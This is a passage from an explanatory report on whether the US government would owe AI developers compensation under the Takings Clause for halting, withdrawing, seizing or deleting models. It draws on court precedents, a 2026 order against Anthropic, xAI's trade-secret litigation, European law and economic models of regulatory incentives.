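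Anthropic had also argued publicly for such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June the company repeated that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases, but said they should do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet this standard. Anthropic might find it embarrassing to demand payment when officials use a power it supports, although it could bring a takings claim without disputing the power itself.

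Not going to court in June also hurt Anthropic's chances of compensation less than it would have in Germany, where E.ON lost its damages claim because it had never challenged the closure of its reactors. Anthropic would have until June 2032 to file a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which has a six-year time limit.

### A request instead of an order

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its next generation of models. It had previewed them to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the restricted model as GPT-5.6.

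The request came while the government was setting up voluntary cooperation with developers under an executive order of 2 June. The request needed no statute and gave OpenAI no order to challenge. It would also make compensation harder to win, because a developer that agrees to hold back a model must first show that the delay was the government's act. In the car dealers' case, that depended on whether officials had coerced the car makers or persuaded them.

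OpenAI had some reason to feel pressured. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that an unnamed official had told Axios the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release before issuing the order. A developer that receives such a request after June 2026 knows that an order may follow if it refuses, but to win compensation it would need evidence that officials had threatened it, or at least that it had no realistic choice.

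## Whether a halted AI developer would have a claim under present law

No court has decided whether an order to halt an AI model takes the developer's property. The closest rulings concern gold mines, eagle feathers, pesticide data and a video app. They suggest that a halted developer, unlike AIG's shareholders, could usually prove a real loss. Its claim would probably still fail, because courts seldom treat an order to stop using property as a taking.

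### What the developer owns

Chips and data centres are ordinary property, and the government would normally have to pay if it occupied the buildings or seized the machines. But many developers rent their computing from cloud companies, so they own a contract rather than the hardware. Officials could stop such a developer's training run by ordering the cloud company to cut it off. The developer would then be in much the same position as the heliport operator in Washington, whose customers the government had grounded.

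A developer's most valuable asset is often the model's weights, which are harder to classify. Copyright probably does not cover them, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application. That often leaves trade secret law as the only protection, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*.

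The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and Congress later let the agency use that data when it considered competitors' products. The statute promised confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so the agency's use of data Monsanto submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted earlier or later, because without that promise it could not reasonably expect the agency to keep the data confidential.

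This ruling applies fairly well to model weights that the developer keeps secret. A developer that publishes its weights has no secret for the government to take, so after a halt it could claim only for its other assets.

Contracts with customers are property too, but in the steel and airport-screening cases, the courts held that the government does not take a contract merely by making it impossible or pointless to perform.

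Expected profit has the weakest protection. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a dispute over false advertising, Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of making a profit "is not property in the ordinary sense". A developer that expected to earn $3 billion from a model next year therefore cannot simply claim the $3 billion. It can argue that the expected profit made its weights more valuable, but it must then show that the government took the weights.

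### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's xAI has made the most developed takings argument of any AI firm, though it concerns disclosure, not a halt. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their models' training data. The law does not require them to publish weights or source code, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. xAI sued in December 2025 and asked a federal court to block enforcement while the case went on.

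xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) presents the claim in two ways. One relies on *Cedar Point*, the case about union organisers on farms. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others out, so a law that makes the owner publish it appropriates that right, and the state must pay without any weighing of factors. The other applies the *Penn Central* factors. xAI began developing its datasets in early 2023, about a year before legislators introduced the bill, and the law reaches back to models released since January 2022. Publication would destroy the company's competitive advantage, and the main beneficiaries would be its rivals.

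The company's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court for Massachusetts struck down a law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. According to Musser, one thought disclosure destroyed the secret completely, so the total-loss rule applied. The other thought that rule applied only to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*.

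Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law in March 2026. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but he found the company's case too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

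OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argued that if California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will find it harder to show that the law requires it to disclose any secrets. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

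In August 2025, the same appeals court had rejected a similar claim by drug makers over an Oregon law that lets officials publish pricing secrets when the public interest requires it. The judges declined to apply the total-loss rule to trade secrets. Applying *Penn Central* instead, they reasoned that companies in such a heavily regulated industry should expect disclosure rules. The industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI warned that states could now demand the secrets of any company with "the temerity to operate in a 'highly regulated' industry".

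On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views on the drug makers' petition. They do this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each Term, as Morgan (2026) notes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*.

Even a complete victory for xAI would not show that a halt appropriates a developer's trade secrets, though it might help establish that those secrets are property. The owner of a trade secret can both use it and keep it from others. Forced disclosure destroys the power to keep it from others, whereas a halt interferes only with use and leaves the secret intact. Taking a model offline even makes its secrets safer, because rivals can no longer train their own models on its answers.

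The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about expectations applies more directly, and it mostly weakens developers' claims. Each new AI rule makes the next one easier to foresee, and since June 2026 every American developer has known that the government may order a model offline. The reasoning is somewhat circular, since a government could weaken property rights just by regulating often. A developer that invested in its model before June 2026 would have a better argument than one that started afterwards.

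Developers also cannot use a takings claim to stop the federal government from acting, because *Monsanto* held that an owner who can seek compensation under the Tucker Act must do that instead. xAI can use its takings claim to ask for an injunction against AB 2013 partly because that law provides no way to seek compensation.

### TikTok and the option to sell

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the law was a taking because it would shut the app down there.

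The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected a takings claim for total loss in *TikTok v. Garland*. It reasoned that the law did not destroy all of TikTok's value because ByteDance could sell TikTok before or after the ban took effect. TikTok argued that a sale was impractical, mainly because China restricted the export of its recommendation engine. The judges held that China, not Congress, had caused this difficulty, and added that TikTok could still sell its codebase, brand and large user base without the engine. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only free speech. TikTok had argued only for a total loss, so no court weighed the *Penn Central* factors.

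Similar reasoning would defeat most total-loss claims by AI developers. A developer that can end a halt by repairing a safeguard or obtaining a licence can still return to the market, and it keeps its chips and older models in the meantime. The comparison with ByteDance is weaker if officials demand something that nobody can supply, such as proof that no user will ever bypass a model's safeguards. ByteDance also had about nine months to find a buyer, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes at most to comply with the order of June 2026.

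### Pausing, withdrawing, seizing and deleting

An order to pause a training run closely resembles the wartime order that closed the gold mines. The developer keeps its chips, and it can save the unfinished weights and resume training from them later. The Supreme Court found no taking in the gold-mine case, where the closure lasted nearly 33 months. A court today would apply the *Penn Central* factors.

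The developer's case is weaker than the mine owners' in one respect: a gold mine has only one use, as Justice Harlan pointed out, but most AI chips can run other models or be rented to other customers. An order that forbade any use of the chips would make the developer's situation more like the one Harlan described.

A developer that has to withdraw a finished model has in effect lost the right to sell it. The main precedent is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which concerned traders who had lawfully acquired objects made with eagle feathers before Congress banned their sale. The Supreme Court held that the ban was not a taking, because the traders could still keep the objects, give them away or leave them to their heirs. It called lost future profits "a slender reed" on which to rest a takings claim.

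The government still relies on this reasoning. In March 2026 it urged the Supreme Court not to hear two drug companies' challenge to price negotiations under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Its brief argued that the negotiation programme could not be a physical taking because it did not "compel the surrender" of property, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Government Says SCOTUS Should Skip Pharma Companies’ Challenge to Medicare Negotiation* (2026).

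A developer could reply that nobody trains a model just to own it. But if the order stops only sales, the developer can still use the model for its own research and programming, which may be worth a great deal. Courts would almost certainly treat a withdrawal as a restriction on use and again apply *Penn Central*.

If federal agents removed the chips or took over the data centre, that would be a physical taking, and the developer would have a much better claim. The Supreme Court held in the raisin case that the rule on physical takings protects movable goods as well as land. The government would have to pay even for a short occupation, unless it could rely on the necessity defence. Lenders who had taken the chips as security might have their own claim, as the boat suppliers did in *Armstrong*.

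Seizing weights is less straightforward, because officials can copy them and leave the original in place. The developer can then keep using its model and loses only exclusive control. Under *Monsanto*, it would have a strong claim if the government gave the copy to a competitor, and probably a weak one if officials only tested the copy and then erased it.

An order to delete the weights is the hardest to classify. The government would gain nothing it could use, and the same was true of the oil depots at Manila, which helped it avoid paying for them. But the developer's loss would be permanent and might be complete. The total-loss rule fits those facts but may not cover trade secrets. The bump-stock owners, who faced a similar order, have at least persuaded the Court of Federal Claims to hear their case. If a court refused to apply the total-loss rule, the developer could still argue under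 *Penn Central* that it had lost nearly everything.

The government would not owe compensation for deletion that the law imposes as a penalty. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Under the settlement, the company had to delete the models it had built with users' photos.

### A 60-day halt in figures

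Suppose the government orders a developer to stop all work on a model for 60 days. The developer's computers sit idle at a cost of $10 million a day. Rivals catch up in the meantime, so the model's market value falls from $20 billion to $18.5 billion.

- Idle computing: 60 × $10 million = $600 million
- Fall in the model's value: $1.5 billion, or 7.5 per cent

The developer could not simply add these figures together. It would have used the computing to improve the model, so the lower value partly reflects the same lost work. Its likely award depends on the legal route:

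| Legal route | Likely award |
|---|---|
| Total-loss rule | Nothing |
| *Penn Central* factors | Almost certainly nothing |
| Temporary seizure of the data centre | About $600 million |
| Halt later found unlawful, no seizure | Almost certainly nothing |

The total-loss rule does not apply because the model keeps 92.5 per cent of its value. The developer might argue that it lost all use of the model for 60 days, but in the Lake Tahoe case the Supreme Court refused to measure a loss over only the period of the restriction.

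A loss of 7.5 per cent is far too small for a claim under *Penn Central*. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by the owner of an apartment building who had lost about 18 per cent, and noted that it knew of no case finding a taking where the loss was below half. The turkey breeders who won in *Yancey* had lost 77 per cent. The developer could stress that officials had singled it out without warning, but those factors rarely make up for such a small loss. The government might also ask the court to measure the loss against the value of the whole company. If the company were worth $400 billion, the loss would be less than 0.4 per cent.

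This approach favours small developers. A start-up whose only model fell in value from $2 billion to $400 million would lose $1.6 billion, nearly the same sum as the larger company. But the start-up would have a serious claim, because it would have lost 80 per cent of the model's value.

Now suppose that federal agents take over the data centre for the same 60 days and lock the staff out. Under *Kimball Laundry*, the government would owe the market rent, which is $600 million if the computing would rent for $10 million a day. The developer would prefer to recover the $1.5 billion fall in market value, which is $900 million more, but the Supreme Court refused to measure the laundry owners' compensation that way. The developer could also claim what a customer would have paid to use the model during those weeks, but it would need solid evidence and could not recover twice for the same computing.

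If a court later found that officials had no power to order the halt, the developer would gain little. It had handed nothing over to the government, so it would have no illegal exaction claim. Under *Darby*, it could probably bring a takings claim despite the illegality. But unless there had been a physical taking, the court would apply *Penn Central*, and the loss would still be 7.5 per cent. Michigan's gym owners lost in much the same way.

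The developer might be able to end an illegal halt early by challenging it in court. If a judge lifted the order on day 20, the developer would avoid losing another $400 million in idle computing, but it could not recover the $200 million it had already lost. A judge is unlikely to end a halt early if it was ordered under export control law.

However, if officials had unlawfully seized the data centre, *Darby* could preserve the $600 million claim. In that case, Prost relied on an 1888 Supreme Court decision about land for a dam. Congress had authorised the Secretary of War to take land within a surveyed area, and he was accused of taking land outside it. The Court held that the government had to pay for any land it took outside the area, just as it would for land inside.

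### Why the AIG result does not carry over

Wheeler awarded the AIG shareholders nothing because he concluded that their company would have gone bankrupt without the government's rescue. His ruling no longer has legal force, but under the car dealers' case, courts must still compare the owners' position after the government acted with what it would have been otherwise.

A halted developer is usually in the opposite position from AIG's shareholders, because a solvent company would have gone on training or selling its model if the government had not acted. The developer in the example loses $600 million or $1.5 billion under the same test that put the shareholders' loss at zero. The developer's difficulty is with the earlier step of proving a taking.

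Some developers would still be unable to prove a loss. One that was about to run out of money might have had to stop training anyway, and one that would have paused voluntarily to repair a safeguard could not blame officials for the whole delay. An order that halted every developer at once would do less damage to each, because no rival could catch up. In the example, this might avoid most of the $1.5 billion fall, although the developer would still have paid for idle computing.

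### When the model was too dangerous to run

The government's strongest argument about loss is that a model too dangerous to run had no lawful value, since nobody would pay $20 billion for a model they could never legally use. On this view, the court should compare the developer's position after the halt with what it could lawfully have done without the halt, rather than what it had planned.

Scalia's opinion in *Lucas* supports this. He wrote that the owner of a nuclear power plant would be owed nothing if ordered to remove it after it was found to sit on an earthquake fault. The order might end the only productive use of the land, but nuisance law had never allowed that use, even if nobody had known about the danger. A model that would help ordinary users cause mass casualties is arguably in the same position.

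The argument depends on the danger being real, which the two sides often dispute, as they did in June 2026. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned a company's timber to control a wildfire, and the trial court dismissed the company's claim on the ground of necessity. The Federal Circuit revived the claim, holding that the necessity defence requires an actual emergency and an imminent danger. A government that halts a model would probably have to produce evidence of both. It would also need to show that the law already forbade the dangerous use, and no court has yet held that running an AI model is a nuisance.

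A dangerous model may also have safe uses. The Commerce Department let selected organisations resume using Mythos 5 while the public version stayed offline, which suggests that a model unfit for general release can still be worth a lot. The correct baseline would then be the value of the uses that remained lawful.

Some dangers can also be repaired. If a careful developer would have needed 20 days to fix the model's safeguards, the government could fairly exclude those days from the compensation. In the seizure example, that would reduce the award from $600 million to $400 million, if the computing had no other use during the repair.

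The hardest case is a reasonable mistake, where officials have good grounds to fear a model that turns out to be safe. The baseline argument fails here because the model always had some lawful value. The government might still plead necessity, though *TrinCo* makes that difficult if there was no actual emergency. The dangerous-model argument therefore works best for a model that nobody could have run safely in any form, and few halts are likely to involve such a model.

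### Claims outside the United States

In the European Union, a developer's chance of compensation depends mainly on whether the halt was unlawful. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer can claim damages from the EU if the Commission seriously breached a rule meant to protect people or companies like it and the breach caused its loss. Similar conditions apply when a member state breaks EU law. The developer does not have to show that anyone took its property, so it could recover in some cases where an American court would award nothing.

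A developer that the European Commission halted unlawfully would still have to meet a demanding test to win compensation. The Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT in 2013, and the EU's General Court later annulled that decision because UPS had not seen the final version of an economic model the Commission used against it. UPS claimed about €1.74 billion, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not proved that the breach caused the deal to fail. A developer would have even less chance of compensation if the Commission acted lawfully, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 that EU law provides no general right to compensation for lawful acts.

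The European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions", and the European Court of Human Rights asks whether a government struck a fair balance between the owner and the public. A state must normally pay for property it takes outright, but often need not pay if it only controls how the property is used. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), a firearms dealer complained that Britain's ban on handguns had ruined its business. Britain had paid for the guns but not for lost trade, and the court rejected the complaint, partly because future income is not a possession until someone has earned it or has an enforceable right to it.

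A company has a better chance of winning if the state treated it arbitrarily. In *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008), regulators had cancelled the licences of the country's largest internet provider because it had not reported a change of address. The court found a violation, noting that the regulators had treated other companies more leniently for similar failings. A developer would probably do best to argue that officials had singled it out or refused to hear it.

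Foreign investors may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty, which lets arbitrators order a state to pay. An American company cannot bring such a claim against the United States. A Singaporean investor in that company might be able to under the US-Singapore trade agreement, but the agreement excuses measures that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security.

The claims that followed Argentina's financial crisis of 2001 and 2002 show how unpredictable the result can be. The government stopped gas companies from charging tariffs linked to the dollar, and American investors, including the energy companies CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same treaty. Argentina pleaded necessity each time. One tribunal rejected the plea in 2005 and awarded CMS $133.2 million. Another accepted it in 2006 and excused Argentina for about 17 months, but LG&E won $57.4 million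 for the rest of the period. CMS was able to claim even though it owned only about 29 per cent of the gas company whose income had fallen. American courts would normally have left such a claim to the gas company itself, as the Federal Circuit did with AIG.

Under general international law, necessity excuses a state only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and did not help cause the emergency. A government that halted a dangerous model would therefore struggle to plead necessity if a narrower order, or a few days' work on the safeguards, would have been enough.

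## How liability affects officials and firms

Under present American law, the government could halt most AI models without owing the developer anything. This affects how officials and firms behave, because both act partly on what they expect to pay or receive. In the AIG case, Judge Wheeler worried that officials who never have to pay will ignore the limits on their powers. The opposite worry, that officials who might have to pay will hesitate to act, is at least as old as the story of the Lord Mayor who would not pull down forty houses. Economists have modelled both problems since the 1980s, but there is much less evidence about how officials behave.

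### When a halt is worth its cost

In the simplest account, an official should halt a model if the expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the cost of halting. The 60-day halt, for example, leaves $600 million of computing idle. By this rule, the official should halt a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, because the expected harm is $1 billion, but should let a model run if it has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, because the expected harm is $200 million.

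An agency may not see the choice that way. What it does depends on whether it pays for the halt and whether anyone gives it credit for an accident that never happens:

| Agency's position | Expected harm of $1 billion | Expected harm of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing, gets full credit | Halts | Halts, wrongly |
| Pays $600 million, gets no credit | Lets it run, wrongly | Lets it run |
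| Pays $600 million, gets full credit | Halts | Lets it run |

Most agencies would get some credit for the harm a halt prevents, but probably not much, because people can see an idle data centre but not the accident that was avoided. If the expected harm is $1 billion, an agency that pays full compensation will halt the model only if it gets credit for preventing at least 60 per cent of that harm. Fear of blame encourages halting, since an official who let a dangerous model run would be blamed for the accident. An agency that pays no compensation therefore has a strong reason to halt the model and little to deter it.

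The simple rule also needs two corrections. First, the official should count only the harm that the halt prevents. If the danger returns when the halt ends, or a rival releases a similar model a week later, the benefit may be small. A halt that removed half of the $1 billion risk would not be worth $600 million. Second, the developer's loss can exceed society's. When customers move to a rival, the rival gains part of what the developer loses, so an agency that had to compensate the developer in full would pay more than its decision cost society.

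### Why full payment encourages overinvestment

In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) make the best-known economic argument against full compensation. They consider a landowner who must decide how much to build before knowing whether the government will take the land. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, restate the model to also cover restrictions on use.

Let V(x) be the value of a project after its owner has spent x on it, and let p be the probability that the government stops it, in which case the owner loses everything. Society does best if the owner keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected value:

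(1 − p)V′(x) = 1

Here V′(x) is the value that the last dollar adds if the project goes ahead. An owner who will receive the full value V(x) after a halt can ignore p and spends until V′(x) = 1, just as if there were no risk.

Suppose a developer can build either of two models, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for good.

- The smaller model costs $100 million and would be worth $400 million, so its expected value after costs is $100 million.
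- The larger model costs $400 million and would be worth $800 million, so its expected value after costs is zero.

The smaller model is the better investment for society. But full compensation guarantees the developer a profit of $300 million on the smaller model and $400 million on the larger one, so it builds the larger one. Taxpayers can expect to pay $400 million in compensation, the same amount as the developer's profit.

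Paying nothing removes this incentive, but a fixed payment works just as well. If the developer would get $400 million after a halt whichever model it had built, its expected profit would be $300 million on the smaller model and $200 million on the larger. The argument is therefore against payments that rise with the amount invested, although it is often remembered as a case for zero compensation.

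It also assumes that the owner cannot influence the government's decision. Blume and colleagues found that when the decision depends on what the owner has done, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. If officials weigh a project's value before stopping it, an owner who expects too little compensation has a reason to increase the loss that stopping it would cause. An AI developer could do this by getting hospitals and banks to depend on a model before anyone had examined it closely.

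Full compensation also weakens the incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a developer would lose $400 million if its model were halted, and safeguards costing $50 million would cut the chance of a halt from 50 to 25 per cent. A developer that expects no compensation would buy the safeguards, because they reduce its expected loss by $100 million. A developer that expects full compensation would need another reason to buy them, such as protecting its reputation.

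Not all economists accept that compensation distorts investment. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, argues that it affects neither how much landowners invest nor how much land they let the government acquire. In this type of model, landowners also pay the taxes that finance compensation, in proportion to the value of their property, so spending more on a building raises an owner's expected compensation and tax bill by the same amount. That is plausible for a town full of similar houses, but it does not fit AI, where a handful of developers would receive the money and the general taxpayer would supply nearly all of it.

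### The incentive to release early

Paying no compensation also creates a problem, because an owner who fears a ban may try to act before it takes effect. Suppose a developer could release a model now and earn $300 million, or test it for six months and earn $400 million from a better version. There is an even chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it now would cause $500 million of harm, while testing would reveal the danger and officials would ban the release.

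An early release is worth $50 million to society, which is the $300 million of earnings less $250 million of expected harm. Waiting is worth $200 million. But if the developer does not have to pay for the harm, it compares $300 million now with an even chance of $400 million later, and releases the model. A promise of more than $200 million in the event of a ban would make it wait. In a model of this kind, Miceli and Segerson show that only compensation equal to the harm avoided always leads to the right choice. (Making the developer liable for the harm would also work, and would cost the public nothing.)

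There is good evidence that owners hurry to act when they expect an unpaid restriction. Under the Endangered Species Act, the presence of a red-cockaded woodpecker can stop a landowner from felling trees, normally without payment. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They found that owners were more likely to harvest plots close to the birds' colonies, and harvested them at a younger age. The study doesn't show how much the owners' decisions would have changed if they had expected payment.

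Publishing a model's weights is the nearest AI equivalent to felling trees, because nobody can recall the copies or put the trees back. Officials can still withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's servers, as they did in June 2026, so releasing such a model early gives the developer less protection.

### Whether investors can insure themselves

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) asked why the government should protect investors from changes in its own policy when it does not protect them from most other risks. A factory owner may lose money because a competitor invents something better or because a regulator bans the product. The market normally determines how far investors protect themselves against competition, and Kaplow thought it could do the same for regulation. An insurer would charge more for a riskier project, whereas public compensation is free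 to the owner. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1989) argued that public relief is inefficient even if private insurance also makes people careless.

But hardly anyone sells such insurance. Shavell (2024) points out that Blume and Rubinfeld (1984) and Masur and Nash (2010) also noted its absence. Blume and Rubinfeld concluded that the government should provide the protection itself, at least for owners who cannot easily bear the risk. Insurers do cover investors against expropriation by foreign governments, so the risk is insurable in principle. However, they would find it hard to estimate the chance that the US government will halt a particular AI model, and the developer would know much more about the model than they would.

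For a large AI company, a lack of insurance may not matter much, because its shareholders can spread their money over many firms. It matters more for a start-up whose founders have everything invested in one model. Kaplow later wrote that readers had often overlooked the qualifications in his 1986 article, and blamed this partly on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

### Paying only for halts that were not worth it

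If paying always and paying never both have bad effects, a natural solution is to pay only when the government made the wrong decision. Miceli and Segerson (1994), in *Regulatory Takings*, proposed such a rule. Let B be the benefit of stopping the project, and let x* be the amount the owner should have invested. Compensation C is then:

- C = V(x) if B < V(x*)
- C = 0 if B ≥ V(x*)

For the developer above, the right investment was $100 million, and the model's value at that investment, V(x*), is $400 million. The government owes nothing if a permanent halt prevents $500 million of expected harm, but it must pay the model's full value if the halt prevents only $300 million. An agency that cares about money will therefore stop the model only when stopping is worthwhile. Building the larger model doesn't help the developer, because the threshold stays at $400 million however much the developer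 spends.

If everyone behaves as the model predicts, the threat of having to pay compensation is enough to stop the government from ever making an inefficient order, so it never pays. It therefore doesn't need to fund compensation through taxes that would discourage useful activity elsewhere.

Miceli and Segerson think the rule explains much of what American courts already do. It fits the Virginia cedar case well, since the orchards were worth more than the cedars. It fits the gold mine case less easily, because the wartime order moved few miners into copper and so probably did more harm than good, yet the mine owners received nothing. Under the rule, the government could still owe nothing if the order looked worthwhile in October 1942, but the Supreme Court did not consider whether it did.

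A court applying this test to AI would have to estimate the probability of a kind of accident that may never have happened. In the dispute over Fable 5, a judge would have had to decide whether the government or Anthropic was right about the jailbreak before calculating B. Hindsight would make this harder, because almost any halt looks wasteful once the model turns out to be safe.

Mistakes by the court would bring back some of the hesitation that the rule is supposed to prevent. If an agency thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a judge will wrongly rule against a justified halt and award $400 million, its expected bill for ordering the halt is $120 million.

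### Who pays when the government loses

All of this assumes that officials care how much the government pays, which some legal scholars doubt. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to change because its owners lose money, but the head of an agency neither keeps its savings nor covers its losses. Officials respond to votes and political pressure, so a large award affects them only if voters notice it and mind. Compensation can even be popular if its recipients are well organised and the taxpayers who fund it barely notice. Defenders of liability reply that awards still hurt officials politically, because money spent on judgments cannot be spent on things voters want.

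That reply is weaker in the federal government, where the agency at fault usually does not pay. Congress created the Judgment Fund in 1956 to pay court judgments without a separate vote each time. The fund has no fixed budget and needs no annual approval. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*, agencies have to reimburse it only for certain contract disputes and for discrimination and whistleblower claims by federal employees, a list that does not include takings claims. If the landlords in *Darby* settle for $1 billion, the CDC will normally not have to pay any of it from its own budget.

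Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* puts total payments from the fund between 2008 and 2025 at about $60 billion. In 2020, payments rose from $1.5 billion to $14.2 billion, mostly because of contract claims.

A common fund can fail to restrain officials, and it can also help them stop something they dislike. In 2026 the Trump administration began using the Judgment Fund to pay companies to give up their offshore wind leases. The fund may pay settlements only where a lawsuit exists or is imminent, and Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that nobody had filed one. The cost had reached $4 billion by September, according to Roll Call's *New critique of offshore wind clawbacks* (2026). That month eight attorneys general sued to block two of the deals, worth a total of $1.4 billion, according to *AG Campbell Files Lawsuits Challenging Illegal Offshore Wind Buyouts* (Massachusetts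 Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The administration was already hostile to wind power, so the buyouts don't prove that easy access to money caused the cancellations. But they do show that a duty to compensate may do little to restrain officials when someone else provides the money. An administration that wanted an AI model withdrawn could offer its developer a similar deal, and the developer would then have no reason to test the government's powers in court.

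By contrast, cities and counties often have to pay from their own budgets. Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are averse to risk, so the threat of a large takings judgment may deter them too much, and he proposes reducing what they owe. The agency in the table that pays in full and gets no credit therefore resembles a small city more than the Commerce Department.

Lawsuits can also hurt officials in ways unrelated to money. The AIG shareholders won no damages, but Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner had to testify, and the government's private legal doubts became public. An official might well fear such testimony and disclosure more than an award from the Judgment Fund.

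### What officials risk personally

An official's "legal risk" includes three risks that can be expected to affect behaviour differently, though people often talk about them as one. The first is that the state has to pay compensation. The second is personal liability, where officials would pay damages themselves. The third is a ruling that an order is invalid, which ends the order but may not cost anyone money.

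Personal liability was once a serious risk for military officers. When the Supreme Court ruled for the merchant whose wagons the army had taken to Chihuahua, the judgment was against Colonel Mitchell himself. Officers like him had to hope that Congress would reimburse them.

Federal officials today have much more protection. Under a 1988 statute, the United States replaces an employee as defendant when somebody sues over a tort committed on the job. The statute does not cover violations of the Constitution, but *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982) protects officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) also made it very difficult to bring constitutional claims against federal officers in new situations. An official who mistakenly halted an AI model in good faith would almost certainly pay nothing. The official would be more likely to lose office, as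 the Danish food minister did after the mink cull.

The prospect of losing in court does not always deter officials either. On 3 August 2021 President Biden said most constitutional scholars expected the courts to reject a new eviction ban, but that the litigation would at least give the government more time to distribute rental aid. The CDC issued the ban that day, and the Supreme Court ended it a little over three weeks later. This is only one case, and the political pressure to protect tenants was intense. But the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an official who wanted only a short halt could reason the same way.

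### Whether the law stopped a rescue of Lehman

The Federal Reserve let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt the day before it agreed to save AIG, and officials said the law had prevented them from rescuing Lehman.

Bernanke (2010), in *Lessons from the Failure of Lehman Brothers*, told Congress that Lehman had needed new capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, but that no government agency had the power to provide capital or an unsecured guarantee. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, explained in *Too Big to Fail* that the British bank Barclays was willing to buy Lehman but could not guarantee Lehman's trades until Barclays' shareholders had voted. The Fed could lend only against good security, so it could not issue an unsecured, or what Baxter called "naked", guarantee in the meantime. He said the Fed could lend to AIG because AIG could pledge its healthy insurance companies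 as security.

The economist Laurence Ball examined the records of two official investigations and rejected this explanation. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) found extensive discussion of how the Fed might help Lehman, but no sign that anyone had worked out whether Lehman's collateral was sufficient, and no sign that legal barriers had deterred officials. In *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, Ball (2018) concluded that officials raised the collateral and legal issues only after the bankruptcy.

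Ball also did the calculation that he thought was missing. He estimated that Lehman needed about $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme would have accepted. He then tried an extreme case in which Lehman had to repay everything except its long-term debt immediately:

- Total liabilities: $570 billion
- Long-term debt not yet due: $115 billion
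- Cash needed: $455 billion
- Assets available as security: $570 billion

On these figures the loan would have been safe unless the assets lost more than a fifth of their value.

The officials' changing explanations for not rescuing Lehman count against them. On 23 September 2008 Bernanke told Congress that the government had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first mentioned inadequate collateral two weeks later, and afterwards said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When a commission of inquiry asked him in writing how large the collateral shortfall had been, he did not answer. The Fed had also refused to let Lehman's London business borrow under its lending programme, although it allowed the London businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch to do so from the following week.

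Ball thinks the main reason was political. Paulson effectively made the decision, though he had no legal authority over the Fed's loans, and he had said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Officials also underestimated the damage the bankruptcy would do.

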